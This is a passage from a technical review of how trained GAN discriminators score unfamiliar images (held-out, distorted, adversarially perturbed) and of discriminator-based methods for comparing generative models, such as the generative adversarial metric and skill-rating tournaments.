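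For a discriminator trained on equal numbers of real and fake samples, the best constant guess is 0.5. With nine real samples to every fake, it would be 0.9. For a least-squares discriminator with targets of 1 and −1, again with equal numbers, it is 0. A Wasserstein critic has no best constant, because its objective is the difference between two averages, which is zero for every constant. Kang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't predict a critic's score on unfamiliar inputs.

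Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, three loss functions, and both image and text networks. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, blurred faces, and product reviews by other users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. An average output of 0.5 meant the classifier could not separate the two sets, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. As this number rose, the main network's predictions moved closer to the best constant guess. The trend held across losses and architectures, over five training runs each. For the review dataset, however, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, which may have made the drift look stronger there.

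Kang and colleagues trace the drift toward a constant output to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and after training these matrices respond strongly only to the few directions that the training images use. The features of an unfamiliar image line up less well with those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. By the end, the bias terms account for most of the output. When the researchers set the features entering the final layers to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

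They also prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks with a single bias term in the last layer. In the limit of long training, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. For a discriminator, the bias would be zero if half of those examples were real and half fake. Batches with equal numbers of real and fake examples don't guarantee this, since most of the examples closest to the boundary could be fake.

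When a classifier's outputs drift toward the best constant guess, they could also be shrinking toward zero. Kang and colleagues argue against this explanation using networks that predict both a number and its variance, because the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs. We could not tell the two explanations apart in a discriminator trained on equal amounts of real and fake data, because its best constant guess is also a logit of zero.

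The drift often seems to be only partial, judging by the confidence that Hein and colleagues measured on ordinary, unscaled images. Each classifier below had ten classes, so a uniform guess would give a confidence of 0.10.

| Training data | Mean confidence on its own test images | On another kind of image | On smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.49 (gray CIFAR-10 photographs) | 0.46 |
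| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.73 (CIFAR-10 photographs) | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.80 (house numbers) | 0.83 |

Confidence fell on every unfamiliar set, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it stayed far above 0.10. Anyone relying on a neutral output from these classifiers to identify unfamiliar images would have missed many of them.

### What makes the score drift or grow

The results of Hein and colleagues and Kang and colleagues are compatible because the two groups changed their inputs in different ways. Hein and colleagues scaled their inputs without changing their direction. In a ReLU network, multiplying an image by a large factor eventually makes the late features grow in proportion, so they outweigh the bias terms. Kang and colleagues changed the content, for example by rotating digits or adding noise, and kept pixel values within or near the usual range. Unfamiliar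 content at the usual brightness tends to make the late features smaller, so the bias terms largely determine the output.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, reach a similar reconciliation using the neural tangent kernel. They prove that some training sets make the output of an infinitely wide ReLU network grow without limit. Their proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, which they note is rare in very high dimensions because most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles. Their analysis also suggests that in high dimensions the kernel is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size. Most unfamiliar inputs could then get nearly the same output, although much larger ones would not.

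Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the drift. The first was a set of handwritten digits with small changes designed to make a classifier fail. The changes made the features larger, and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. The second was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces made its predictions drift toward the constant, but adding impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

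A discriminator could plausibly do the same with any texture that separates its real images from its fakes. If its generator leaves a faint grid in every image, the discriminator might confidently score a photograph of a wire fence as fake, even if the photograph resembles the fakes in no other way. The black rectangle has no texture, so its score would depend more on the bias terms and the pixel scale.

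Even where the scores of unfamiliar images drift to about 0.5, a score of 0.5 does not show that an image is unfamiliar. Ordinary photographs also score about 0.5 when the generator imitates them very well.

### What regularizers constrain

Spectral normalization divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch an input. ReLU units can't stretch differences between inputs either, so the logit can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, anywhere in the input space. This limit is loose for images. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a house-number image by 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1, moves the image by 10 units. Over that distance, the limit allows the logit to rise from 0 to 10, which raises the score from 0.5 to 0.99995.

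The gradient penalty acts only between real and generated images, so the scores beyond them depend on the architecture. In the earlier example with a real point at 0 and a fake at 1, a ReLU critic that continues in a straight line past the fake scores −4.5 at x = 5. A critic that bends at the fake to a slope of −3 scores −12.5 there and has the same penalty.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, applies to the whole network. Hein and colleagues note that it is known to reduce overconfidence, and they used it for every classifier in the table above. The house-number classifier still had an average confidence of 0.72 on noise.

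The length of training also acts as a regularizer. For a critic of infinite width with no slope limit, Franceschi and colleagues show that

score(x) = starting score(x) + t × (average over real y of k(x, y) − average over fakes y of k(x, y))

where t is the training time. Training twice as long moves every score twice as far from its starting value, including the black rectangle's. They connect this to the common practice of giving the discriminator only a few steps per round.

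With a Gaussian kernel, this critic is the same, up to scale, as one trained with Gaussian noise added to both sets of images and a penalty on large scores. It computes the difference between the two smoothed densities. Both densities approach zero far from the data, so the score returns to its starting value. The optimal discriminator under Gaussian noise instead depends on the ratio of the densities, and its score approached 0 or 1 far from the data. The loss therefore affects scores far from the data even when the noise is the same.

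Layer normalization limits the output more directly. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values leaves the result unchanged. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded for every input, however large. In small one-dimensional experiments, the outputs of networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with it soon leveled off. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks on small proteins to predict a measure of structural similarity and tested them on larger ones. Layer normalization raised the share of variance explained from 0.31 to 0.50 on the large proteins but made almost no difference on small ones.

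These networks predicted numbers with a squared-error loss, and the bound depends on the size of the training targets. The original GAN loss has no finite target for the logit, so the bound doesn't carry over directly. Even a bounded logit can give a confident score, since a logit that levels off at 10 gives 0.99995. Kang and colleagues found that late features shrank in the same way with layer normalization, with batch normalization and with neither, but they did not test spectral normalization or GAN discriminators.

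## What trained discriminators say about held-out, distorted and perturbed images

A discriminator's score on an unfamiliar image depends on the details of the particular trained network, so theory can rarely predict it and researchers have to measure it. Few have done so directly, and most of their results date from 2018 to 2020. Results for held-out photographs are the easiest to interpret because these images have a correct score.

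### Held-out photographs

The optimal discriminator would treat held-out photographs like training photographs. BigGAN's developers tested whether trained discriminators do this in 2018, and *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* quotes their test. They suspected memorization because the discriminator's loss fell toward zero during training. They showed photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled images, to discriminators from training runs that had not collapsed, and counted how many each discriminator labeled real.

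The discriminators labeled more than 98% of the training photographs real, but only 50 to 55% of the held-out ones, whichever regularization method the developers used. The developers concluded that the discriminators were memorizing the training set. They didn't consider this a defect, because a discriminator's purpose is to give the generator a useful training signal.

The developers also described 50 to 55% as no better than random guessing, which is slightly misleading because random guessing would also label about half of the fakes real. The discriminator's loss was close to zero, which is possible only if it rejected nearly all of them. If it accepted 52% of new photographs and 2% of fakes, it would be right (0.52 + 0.98) / 2 = 75% of the time on an equal mix of the two. The discriminators treated new photographs very differently from training photographs, but their scores probably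 still helped distinguish new photographs from fakes.

### Why about half of them passed

The forum thread began with someone asking why the discriminator accepted about half of the held-out photographs. A discriminator that had memorized its training set would accept almost none of them, while one that had learned what real photographs look like would accept almost all. The person who asked therefore concluded that the discriminator was using features unrelated to whether a new photograph was real. On this reading, its behavior would be arbitrary on anything other than its training photographs and the generator's images.

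Another participant suggested, while admitting it was hand-waving, that the discriminator memorizes more loosely, learning a fuzzy region around each training photograph. As the generator's images get closer to the photographs, the discriminator would shrink these regions to exclude the fakes. It would classify a held-out photograph as real if the photograph fell inside one of the regions. Exact storage is unlikely, according to the thread, because the discriminator has far fewer parameters than the training set has bytes.

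The two explanations predict different results as a discriminator overfits. About half of the held-out photographs should keep passing as real if its behavior is arbitrary, but fewer and fewer should pass if the regions shrink.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, tracked this process in StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces. They trained it on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs and recorded the discriminator's logits throughout. The logits of real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart. The generated images began to get worse at about the time the overlap disappeared. This happened earlier with smaller training sets.

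To measure overfitting, Karras and colleagues compare three average logits:

r_v = (training average − held-out average) / (training average − generated average)

For example, if the average logits are 2 for training photographs, −1 for held-out photographs and −2 for fakes, r_v is 3/4. In the experiments, the logits of training photographs and fakes moved away from zero by similar amounts in opposite directions, so we can work out roughly what each kind of behavior would look like.

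| How the discriminator treats held-out photographs | Share labeled real | r_v |
|---|---|---|
| Like training photographs | Near 100% | Near 0 |
| Arbitrarily, with logits scattered around zero | Near 50% | Near 0.5 |
| Like fakes | Near 0% | Near 1 |

Karras and colleagues found that held-out photographs scored increasingly like fakes as the discriminator overfit, so r_v rose. But r_v would also rise from 0 to 0.5 if the scores were becoming arbitrary, so this trend alone doesn't settle the dispute.

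Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, provide stronger evidence. They trained BigGAN on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10. The discriminator's accuracy on its training data soon approached 100%, while its accuracy on held-out data kept falling and ended below 30%. The held-out figure presumably counts only real photographs, because a discriminator that rejects nearly all fakes would score at least about 50% on an equal mix. If so, the discriminator ended up rejecting more than 70% of the held-out photographs. The steady fall would be explained if the regions it accepts as real shrank during training, but not if its behavior on held-out photographs were arbitrary, although arbitrary behavior could produce any single figure.

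The fall may happen because the set of training photographs is finite, while the generator keeps making new fakes. Many held-out photographs therefore have only fakes near them among the training examples, and a discriminator that fits those examples will reject the photographs. With fewer training photographs, this should happen to more held-out ones.

BigGAN's 50 to 55% on ImageNet could then be one point on a falling curve for a training set more than a hundred times larger than the CIFAR-10 subsets. But the share of accepted photographs hardly varied between regularization methods, which fits this explanation badly because different methods should slow memorization by different amounts.

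BigGAN's developers also trained it on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, where training stayed stable for much longer. A forum participant calculated that the discriminator would have processed each image only a few times, which makes it less likely to have memorized individual images. If memorization explains the ImageNet result, a discriminator trained on JFT-300M should classify more held-out photographs from that collection as real. The forum participants knew of no such test.

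### Reducing the overfitting

Karras and colleagues reduced overfitting by randomly altering images before passing them to the discriminator. They used 18 transformations, including flips, rotations and color changes, and applied each with the same probability p. They altered both real and fake images, including the fakes used to train the generator. They raised p when the discriminator overfit and lowered it otherwise.

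This adjustment needs a running measure of overfitting. To avoid setting aside scarce photographs, Karras and colleagues average the signs of the logits on training photographs, counting each positive logit as +1 and each negative one as −1. Their target of 0.6 means that 80% of training photographs get a positive logit and 20% a negative one. They report that with this method, overfitting no longer occurred at any training-set size they tried. The 2025 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* still presents both measures and this result.

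Zhao and colleagues shifted images, masked out squares and changed colors when training the discriminator, but not when training the generator. The discriminator classified more than 90% of the altered images correctly but recognized fewer than 10% of the unaltered fakes as fake. The generated images became much worse, and FID rose from about 10 to over 100. Arjovsky and Bottou had warned of this failure in training with added noise, where the generator exploits the discriminator's errors on clean images.

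The discriminator failed even on unaltered fakes, which were close to its training data. But the generator had been trained to raise the discriminator's scores for its fakes, so the discriminator might have misjudged unaltered images from another source less often.

The newest measurements suggest that a classifier can learn to separate real images from fakes without memorizing its training images. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of 40 generators across four datasets, using 45,000 real photographs and 45,000 images from that generator. They trained each classifier for 30 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on held-out images. The classifiers labeled as real a consistently high share of real photographs that weren't used in training.

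These classifiers use the cross-entropy loss of the original GAN discriminator, but they aren't part of a GAN. Their generators stay fixed, and developers use a held-out set to choose which version of the classifier to keep. A GAN discriminator lacks both advantages because it is trained against a changing generator, and its developers usually choose when to stop by looking at the generated images.

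### Distorted photographs

In an appendix to *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson and colleagues tested discriminators on distorted real photographs of house numbers, which differ more from the training photographs than held-out ones do. They used six distortions at nine strengths each. The discriminators came from three GANs trained on house numbers: an ordinary DCGAN, a Wasserstein GAN, and a GAN whose generator learns to match the average features of real images.

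For each distortion and strength, they calculated a skill rating, a chess-style number that rises when discriminators mistake a set of images for real. They wanted to know whether some distorted photographs might rate as more real than the originals. They describe no such result, but the ratings often did not match the amount of visible damage.

| Distortion | Effect on the rating | Olsson and colleagues' conjecture |
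|---|---|---|
| Lightening | Falls as the distortion gets stronger | None |
| Darkening | Falls further than with lightening | None |
| Gaussian blur | Changes little | Real house-number photographs are often blurry |
| Gaussian noise | Very low at every strength, and lowest at low and medium strengths | Early generators produce similar noise |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) | Same pattern as Gaussian noise | Same as for Gaussian noise |
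| Black rectangles | Lowest with a few small rectangles, and only mildly reduced when they cover most or all of the image | Sharp edges are more typical of real images than of fakes |

Olsson and colleagues did not test these conjectures. The one about blur is plausible, because a blurred photograph of a house number could easily have come from the real data, so accepting it wouldn't be a mistake. The blur conjecture also fits the one about noise. If discriminators use fine-grained noise as evidence that an image is fake, blurring a photograph removes some of that evidence.

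These discriminators had trained on real and generated images that both carried Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, so noise at that level did not distinguish fake images from real ones. The conjecture about noise can therefore explain why photographs with Gaussian noise rate so badly only if even the weakest Gaussian noise in the test was stronger than the noise in training. The salt-and-pepper noise was a different kind, so it would have been unfamiliar at any strength.

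Olsson and colleagues say they have no clear hypothesis for the U shape, in which photographs with medium noise score worse than those with heavy noise. Photographs with medium noise may look most like the output of generators early in training, while those with heavy noise may look like neither the real images nor the fakes. Comparing the noisy photographs with images from early checkpoints would test this.

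The explanation for the black rectangles, that sharp edges made an image look real, fits the results worst. Adding a few small rectangles should then have raised the rating, but those images were rated lowest. A completely covered image is uniformly black and has no edges, yet its rating dropped only slightly more than those of the lightened photographs. A simpler explanation is that a uniform image lacks the texture these discriminators had learned to associate with fakes. This too is a guess, but it would also account for the low ratings of noise.

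The ratings combine real-or-fake decisions from many checkpoints of three GANs, so they can't show how confident any one discriminator was or whether results for the black images differed between the GANs. The photographs were also only 32 by 32 pixels. The experiment is still useful because it shows that these discriminators did not reliably reject the black rectangle.

### Adversarially perturbed photographs

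An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Santhanam and Grnarova asked whether a GAN discriminator could detect such changes without having trained on any.

They trained a classifier and a GAN on the same data and attacked only the classifier. The simplest of their five attacks computes how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel value, and then moves every value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

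perturbed image = image + ε × sign(slope of the classifier's loss)

Three of the other attacks take repeated steps instead of one. The fifth looks for the direction in which the classifier's output changes most.

Santhanam and Grnarova tested the attacks on handwritten digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The discriminator tended to score the perturbed images lower than the clean ones for every attack on every dataset. The attacks differed in how much they reduced the classifier's accuracy. On house numbers, one cut it from 87% to 13%, while another cut it only to 67%. The discriminator tended to give lower scores to images from the more damaging attacks.

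The clean images were held out from training, and the discriminators scored most of them high. This differs from the BigGAN result. These GANs were small and trained for only 2,000 steps on the digits and clothing and 40,000 on the other two datasets, which may have left less time for memorization. Some clean CIFAR-10 photographs scored low, and Santhanam and Grnarova found that these tended to contain patches and unnatural-looking artifacts.

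A discriminator can score two groups of images differently and still be a poor detector. Santhanam and Grnarova suggest treating any image that scores below the average for perturbed images as an attack. If the perturbed images' scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of them will score above it and go undetected.

They also concede that the discriminator may give high scores in regions where it had no training examples, as their map of a two-Gaussian GAN suggests. Their argument for the detector therefore requires only that common attacks avoid those high-scoring regions, which they checked for five attacks. The argument doesn't cover a black rectangle or an attack designed to find a high-scoring region.

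These perturbations could also be easy to detect because they move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, which leaves a fine-grained pattern across the image. The low ratings of noisy house numbers suggest that discriminators may already be sensitive to such patterns. The changes are also small. With pixel values from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.05, all 3,072 values of a house-number image change by 0.05, which moves the image by about 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8, compared with about 55 between an all-black image and an all-gray one. The detector's success is therefore evidence only about one kind of small change to a familiar photograph.

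None of the five attacks tried to fool the discriminator. An attacker with access to it could add its score to the objective and search for a change to the image that misleads the classifier while keeping the score high. In Zhao and colleagues' failed experiment, the generator used the discriminator's gradients to make clean fakes that passed more than 90% of the time, which shows how well those gradients can guide such a search.

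Santhanam and Grnarova attribute their result to perturbed images lying outside the data manifold, the thin set of images that the GAN has learned. Later work makes this explanation doubtful. In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) searched for the noise input that made a trained generator best reproduce a given image. The search worked for images the generator had made. For training photographs, the error was about ten times larger, and the closest match was often a realistic picture of something else, such as a different bird.

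So clean training photographs also lie outside the set of images that these generators can produce, which means that lying outside it can't be what distinguishes a perturbed photograph from a clean one. Friedman and Weiss studied larger and newer generators and didn't test discriminators. Their result doesn't change the measured difference in scores, but it removes the main reason to expect the same difference for other unfamiliar images.

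### Images far from both distributions

The best evidence that discriminators judge images far from the data arbitrarily comes from comparing several discriminators. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently trained four GANs on the same two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, centered at (5, 5). They then trained each discriminator for another 10,000 steps to form a clear boundary between real and generated points. The four boundaries were all different, and none enclosed the real data.

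Each discriminator's boundary separated the cloud from the points its own generator produced, so one discriminator could classify a point outside the cloud as real while another classified it as fake. Choi and colleagues attribute these differences to the randomness of GAN training, which pairs each discriminator with a different generator. This was a toy problem, but training is also random in image GANs, so the mild penalty for black images in the house-number experiment may not reappear if someone retrains the same three GANs.

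Ristori and colleagues found a more regular pattern in their 2026 classifiers, each of which was much better at recognizing fakes from its own generator than fakes from any other. Each classifier usually labeled as real the images from generators trained on other datasets, and often those from other generators trained on its own dataset. Ristori and colleagues conclude that the classifiers detect one generator's artifacts and label an image real when those are missing. If so, the classifiers would also label a black rectangle real, because it has none of those artifacts.

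Their conclusion covers any input outside the fakes used in training, which is broader than their tests. Their unfamiliar images were generated pictures of ordinary subjects, such as faces and bedrooms, not noise or plain colors. The noisy house numbers are a counterexample for GAN discriminators, since they were unfamiliar but still got very low ratings. A discriminator can reject an image that no generator made if its texture resembles that of the fakes used in training.

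Friedman and Weiss tested whether unfamiliar images can be detected without the discriminator, by measuring how closely a generator can reproduce them. They used generators trained on other subjects, with plain single-color images and house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. For most of the generators, this method did worse than random guessing. One generator trained only on photographs of blue herons could sometimes reproduce a plain color better than it could reproduce a heron from its own training set.

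## Using discriminators to compare generative models

Comparing how often two GANs' generators fool their own discriminators is not enough to show which generator is better, even if both GANs were trained on the same photographs. Suppose that 40% of the first generator's images pass as real and 20% of the second's do. The first generator may be better, or the first discriminator may be worse.

Optimal discriminators would remove the ambiguity. Goodfellow and colleagues proved in 2014 that the highest V a discriminator can reach against a fixed generator is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the real and generated distributions are. A lower maximum would therefore mean a better generator. But trained discriminators fall short of the maximum by unknown amounts. Even the maximum can't distinguish two generators if neither one's support overlaps the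 real one, because it is zero for both, however different their images look.

The natural remedy is to swap the discriminators, so that each scores the other generator's images. But neither discriminator was trained on those images, and even an optimal discriminator may score them high only because its own generator rarely produces anything similar. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether swapped discriminators rank generators sensibly.

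### The generative adversarial metric

Im, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*, proposed the first version of this swap, which they called the generative adversarial metric. It takes two GANs, with generators G₁ and G₂ and discriminators D₁ and D₂, and computes two ratios of error rates:

r_test = (error of D₁ on held-out real images) / (error of D₂ on held-out real images)

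r_sample = (error of D₁ on images from G₂) / (error of D₂ on images from G₁)

If D₁ accepts 10% of G₂'s images as real and D₂ accepts 30% of G₁'s, r_sample is 1/3. When r_test is close to 1, the first GAN wins if r_sample is below 1, and the second wins if it is above 1. Otherwise the result is a tie. The r_test condition keeps a GAN from winning just because its discriminator labels almost everything fake. Such a discriminator would accept few of the other GAN's images, but it would also reject many held-out photographs, which would move r_test away from 1.

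However, the condition doesn't test how the discriminators judge the unfamiliar images. If each discriminator has learned only to spot a flaw in its own generator's images, both would accept held-out photographs, so r_test would meet the condition. But r_sample would depend on whether one generator's images happen to have the other's flaw.

Im and colleagues used the metric to compare three versions of their own GAN, whose generator builds up an image in steps. GRAN1, GRAN3 and GRAN5 use one, three and five steps.

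| Training data | Contest | r_test | r_sample | Declared winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GRAN1 vs. GRAN3 | 0.79 | 1.75 | GRAN3 |
| CIFAR-10 | GRAN1 vs. GRAN3 | 1.28 | 1.001 | GRAN3 |
| CIFAR-10 | GRAN1 vs. GRAN5 | 1.29 | 1.011 | GRAN5 |
| CIFAR-10 | GRAN3 vs. GRAN5 | 1.00 | 2.289 | GRAN5 |
| Church photographs | GRAN1 vs. GRAN3 | 0.95 | 13.68 | GRAN3 |

The model with more steps won every comparison, but the metric requires a value close to 1, and the top three rows have 0.79, 1.28 and 1.29. In the CIFAR-10 results, a discriminator's error rate evidently depended on which generator it faced, not only on how good that generator was. If each error rate were the product of one number for the generator and one for the discriminator, the ratios would multiply, and GRAN1 against GRAN5 should give about 1.001 × 2.289 ≈ 2.29, but the measured value was 1.011.

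The same discriminators also scored digits from two models that aren't GANs. GRAN3's discriminator accepted only 1% of the digits from a denoising variational autoencoder and 10.6% of those from DRAW, a model that draws in steps. GRAN1's discriminator accepted 5.8% and 34.7%, respectively. Im and colleagues found the DRAW result surprising because DRAW's digits look very good. They suggest that the training of both models favors smooth images that look good but miss some statistics of real handwriting. The GRAN discriminators may also have rejected many unfamiliar digits of any kind. Their error rates on held-out digits would help settle this, but r_test gives only the ratio of two such rates.

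Later comparisons did not always meet the condition on r_test. *CapsuleGAN* (2018) compared a GAN that has a new type of discriminator with an ordinary GAN, and the new one did better on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, r_test was 0.72 and r_sample was 1.0, and either value alone would make the result a tie. *CapsuleGAN* also divided accuracies instead of error rates, following the code that Im and colleagues released. This makes the condition easier to meet. Error rates of 1% and 2% have a ratio of 0.5, but the corresponding accuracies, 99% and 98%, have a ratio of 1.01.

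*Generative Adversarial Parallelization* (2016) calls the metric hard to apply because r_test often differs from 1. Its replacement doesn't require r_test to be close to 1, and scores each generator by the average or worst error rate of a group of discriminators, excluding any that the generator trained against. *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (2016) adapts the original metric to GANs with several discriminators each. Both versions still depend on how discriminators score unfamiliar images.

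### Tournaments and skill ratings

Olsson and colleagues enlarged the contest to a tournament among many saved generators and discriminators. In a match, one discriminator scores a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, with 0.5 as the dividing line. Every image it gets wrong counts as a win for the generator, including real images it labels fake. The generator's win rate in the match is therefore

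win rate = (share of fakes labeled real + share of real images labeled fake) / 2

if the batches are the same size. A discriminator that labels everything fake catches every fake but gets every real image wrong, so the win rate is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. Without the real batch, that discriminator would look unbeatable.

The tournament win rate, the simplest summary, averages a generator's win rates over all discriminators. If every generator is paired with every discriminator, the real images add the same amount to each generator's average, apart from chance differences between batches, so they don't affect the generators' ranking. The real images affect the other summary, the skill rating, much more because it rates discriminators too.

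Olsson and colleagues computed skill ratings with Glicko2, a system for rating chess players. It describes each player's skill with a mean and a standard deviation, which reflects how uncertain the estimate is. Beating a strong discriminator raises a generator's rating more than beating a weak one. For a sense of scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent in chess's older Elo system should score about 0.76 per game. Glicko2 normally increases the uncertainty for players who haven't competed for a while, but Olsson and colleagues switched this off because a saved network doesn't change.

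Win rates and ratings both depend on which networks are in the tournament, so they can't be compared across tournaments. Reproducing a published rating requires the same group of networks.

### Twenty checkpoints from one training run

The first tournament matched 20 checkpoints of the generator against 20 of the discriminator, all from a single DCGAN trained on images of house numbers. There were 400 matches, each with batches of 64 images. Olsson and colleagues compared the results with a classifier score, which is high when a digit classifier classifies each image as a particular digit with high confidence and all ten digits appear. Win rate and skill rating tracked the generator's progress about as well as the classifier score did.

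They then left out all matches between checkpoints from distant points in training. The win rate was no longer informative, because each generator was now matched only against discriminators from a similar point in training. Skill rating still showed the improvement, because it can link an early generator to a late discriminator through the checkpoints between them, much as two chess players can be compared without having met.

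This test was fairly easy for the method, because most of the images each discriminator scored came from earlier or later versions of its own generator. A late discriminator had already trained on images like the early fakes, and an early discriminator had at least trained against an earlier version of the generator that made the late fakes.

Tournaments may be most useful for data that lack a good pretrained classifier. Olsson and colleagues trained a DCGAN on 70,000 hand-drawn pictures of apples and compared the tournament skill rating with two other measures, both of which used features learned from house numbers. A classifier score rated the untrained generator highest. Fréchet distance, which compares the average features of real and generated images and how those features vary together, improved until iteration 1,300 and then leveled off. The skill rating kept rising, and the drawings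 kept looking better. Features learned from house numbers were bound to suit drawings of apples badly, so this result supports using tournaments only where no better measure is available.

### Six house-number models

The larger tournament compared six different models, all trained on house numbers.

| Model | Type | Role in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary DCGAN | Generator and discriminator |
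| 2 | GAN whose generator matches average features | Generator and discriminator |
| 3 | Wasserstein GAN | Generator and discriminator |
| 4 | GAN in which both networks also receive the digit's label | Generator only |
| 5 | GAN whose discriminator picks one of ten digits or "fake" | Generator only |
| 6 | PixelCNN++, which produces an image one pixel at a time | Generator only |

Olsson and colleagues entered 20 checkpoints of each GAN, one version of PixelCNN++ and a player that submitted real photographs. The discriminators of models 4 and 5 require labels that other models' images lack, so 60 discriminators from models 1 to 3 did all the judging.

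The skill rating placed model 5 first among the generators, slightly ahead of models 4 and 1 and slightly behind the real photographs. Classifier score placed model 5 above the real photographs, which can't be right if the aim is to imitate them. Fréchet distance placed model 5 below models 4 and 1 but otherwise gave the same order as the skill rating. When Olsson and colleagues looked at the images, they agreed most with the skill rating, though they call this judgment anecdotal.

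PixelCNN++ is the most interesting model in the comparison because it isn't a GAN and makes different mistakes. Its images tended to be blurry, while those of models 2 and 3 tended to be wobbly. Skill rating and Fréchet distance gave it the same rank, but classifier score placed it below models 2 and 3. Olsson and colleagues thought either ranking was defensible.

This is a success for discriminators judging images from generators they had never trained against, since they could have ranked PixelCNN++ absurdly high or low but did not. However, the result comes from a single tournament with one version of one non-GAN model, and parts of the tournament's design may have affected the ranking.

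- Models 1 to 3 met their own discriminators in a third of their matches, while the others met only strangers. A discriminator has the most practice against its own generator, so this may have favored models 4, 5 and 6. Olsson and colleagues note that they didn't correct for the missing discriminators.
- The same discriminators were almost indifferent to blur in the distortion experiment, so they may have been lenient toward PixelCNN++.
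- A Wasserstein critic's scores have no natural dividing line between real and fake. In the worst case, model 3's critics would label everything real or everything fake. The real batch limits the damage, since each generator would then get a win rate of 0.5.

The rating gap between the real photographs and the best generators also depended on the discriminators used. In an earlier version of the experiment, the discriminators were trained without added noise and used a different normalization method, and the real photographs rated well above every generator. In the final version, the real photographs were barely ahead. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the newer discriminators were worse at telling real photographs from generated images. They consider the ranking correct, but the gap was a poor measure of how much better the real photographs were.

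In Olsson and colleagues' matches between generators and discriminators, the discriminators score one image at a time. A generator that produced the same perfect image of a house number every time would therefore do very well, though it would be useless as a model of the data. The researchers suggest that discriminators could judge whole batches instead.

They offer no theory of when a discriminator should judge unfamiliar generators well. They describe its success as an empirical finding and warn against "blind trust" in the method.

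### When the judges stop being useful

Olsson and colleagues trained a small GAN to imitate a 50-dimensional Gaussian. Its generator was a single linear layer, which can turn Gaussian noise into any other Gaussian, so it could match the target exactly. The generator had learned to imitate the target by about iteration 8,000. Discriminators from that point on were no longer useful for judging samples, even the crude ones from much earlier generators that earlier discriminators had learned to recognize.

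A one-dimensional example shows why. The real distribution has standard deviation 1, and an early generator's samples are too narrow, with standard deviation 0.5. The table gives the optimal discriminator's score against that generator, a perfect one, and an equal mixture of the two.

| x | Early generator only | Perfect generator only | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
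| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The early generator produced too many samples near zero, so a discriminator trained against it scores that region low. Once the generator is perfect, samples near zero are as likely to be real as fake, and the optimal score is 0.5 there and everywhere else. To optimize its objective, the discriminator therefore has to forget the low scores it learned for that region.

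A discriminator can also forget early fakes when the objective doesn't require it to. If those fakes lie in a region with no real data or current generator samples, their scores no longer affect the loss. But training on other samples keeps changing the shared weights, so the old scores drift. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes this problem in GANs generally, where the current discriminator has no access to samples from earlier generators.

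Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, directly measured how much a discriminator forgets. They trained a DCGAN on handwritten digits and saved 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals. They then trained a new discriminator on these sets one after another, along with the real digits, and tested how well it still recognized the earlier fakes. Its accuracy on the previous set dropped steeply each time it moved to a new one. They acknowledge that this isn't ordinary GAN training. The discriminator trained to convergence on each set, which probably made it forget more than it would in a normal run.

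In ordinary training, the discriminator's forgetting can make the generator cycle through the same outputs. Liang and colleagues show this with a GAN trained on eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. The generator produces one cluster at a time, moving to the next when the discriminator learns to reject the current one. By the time the generator has gone around the ring, the discriminator has forgotten the first cluster and accepts it again.

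The house-number tournament would have failed if forgetting were always this severe, because matches between late discriminators and early generators were among its most informative. The late discriminators may have kept their ability because their generators never became perfect, so training still rewarded them for noticing flaws. Olsson and colleagues think discriminators learn to detect one such flaw, fine-grained noise, from early fakes and remain very sensitive to it. These guesses suggest that a tournament becomes less reliable as its generators approach perfection, which is when a fine comparison is most needed.

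### Training against past opponents

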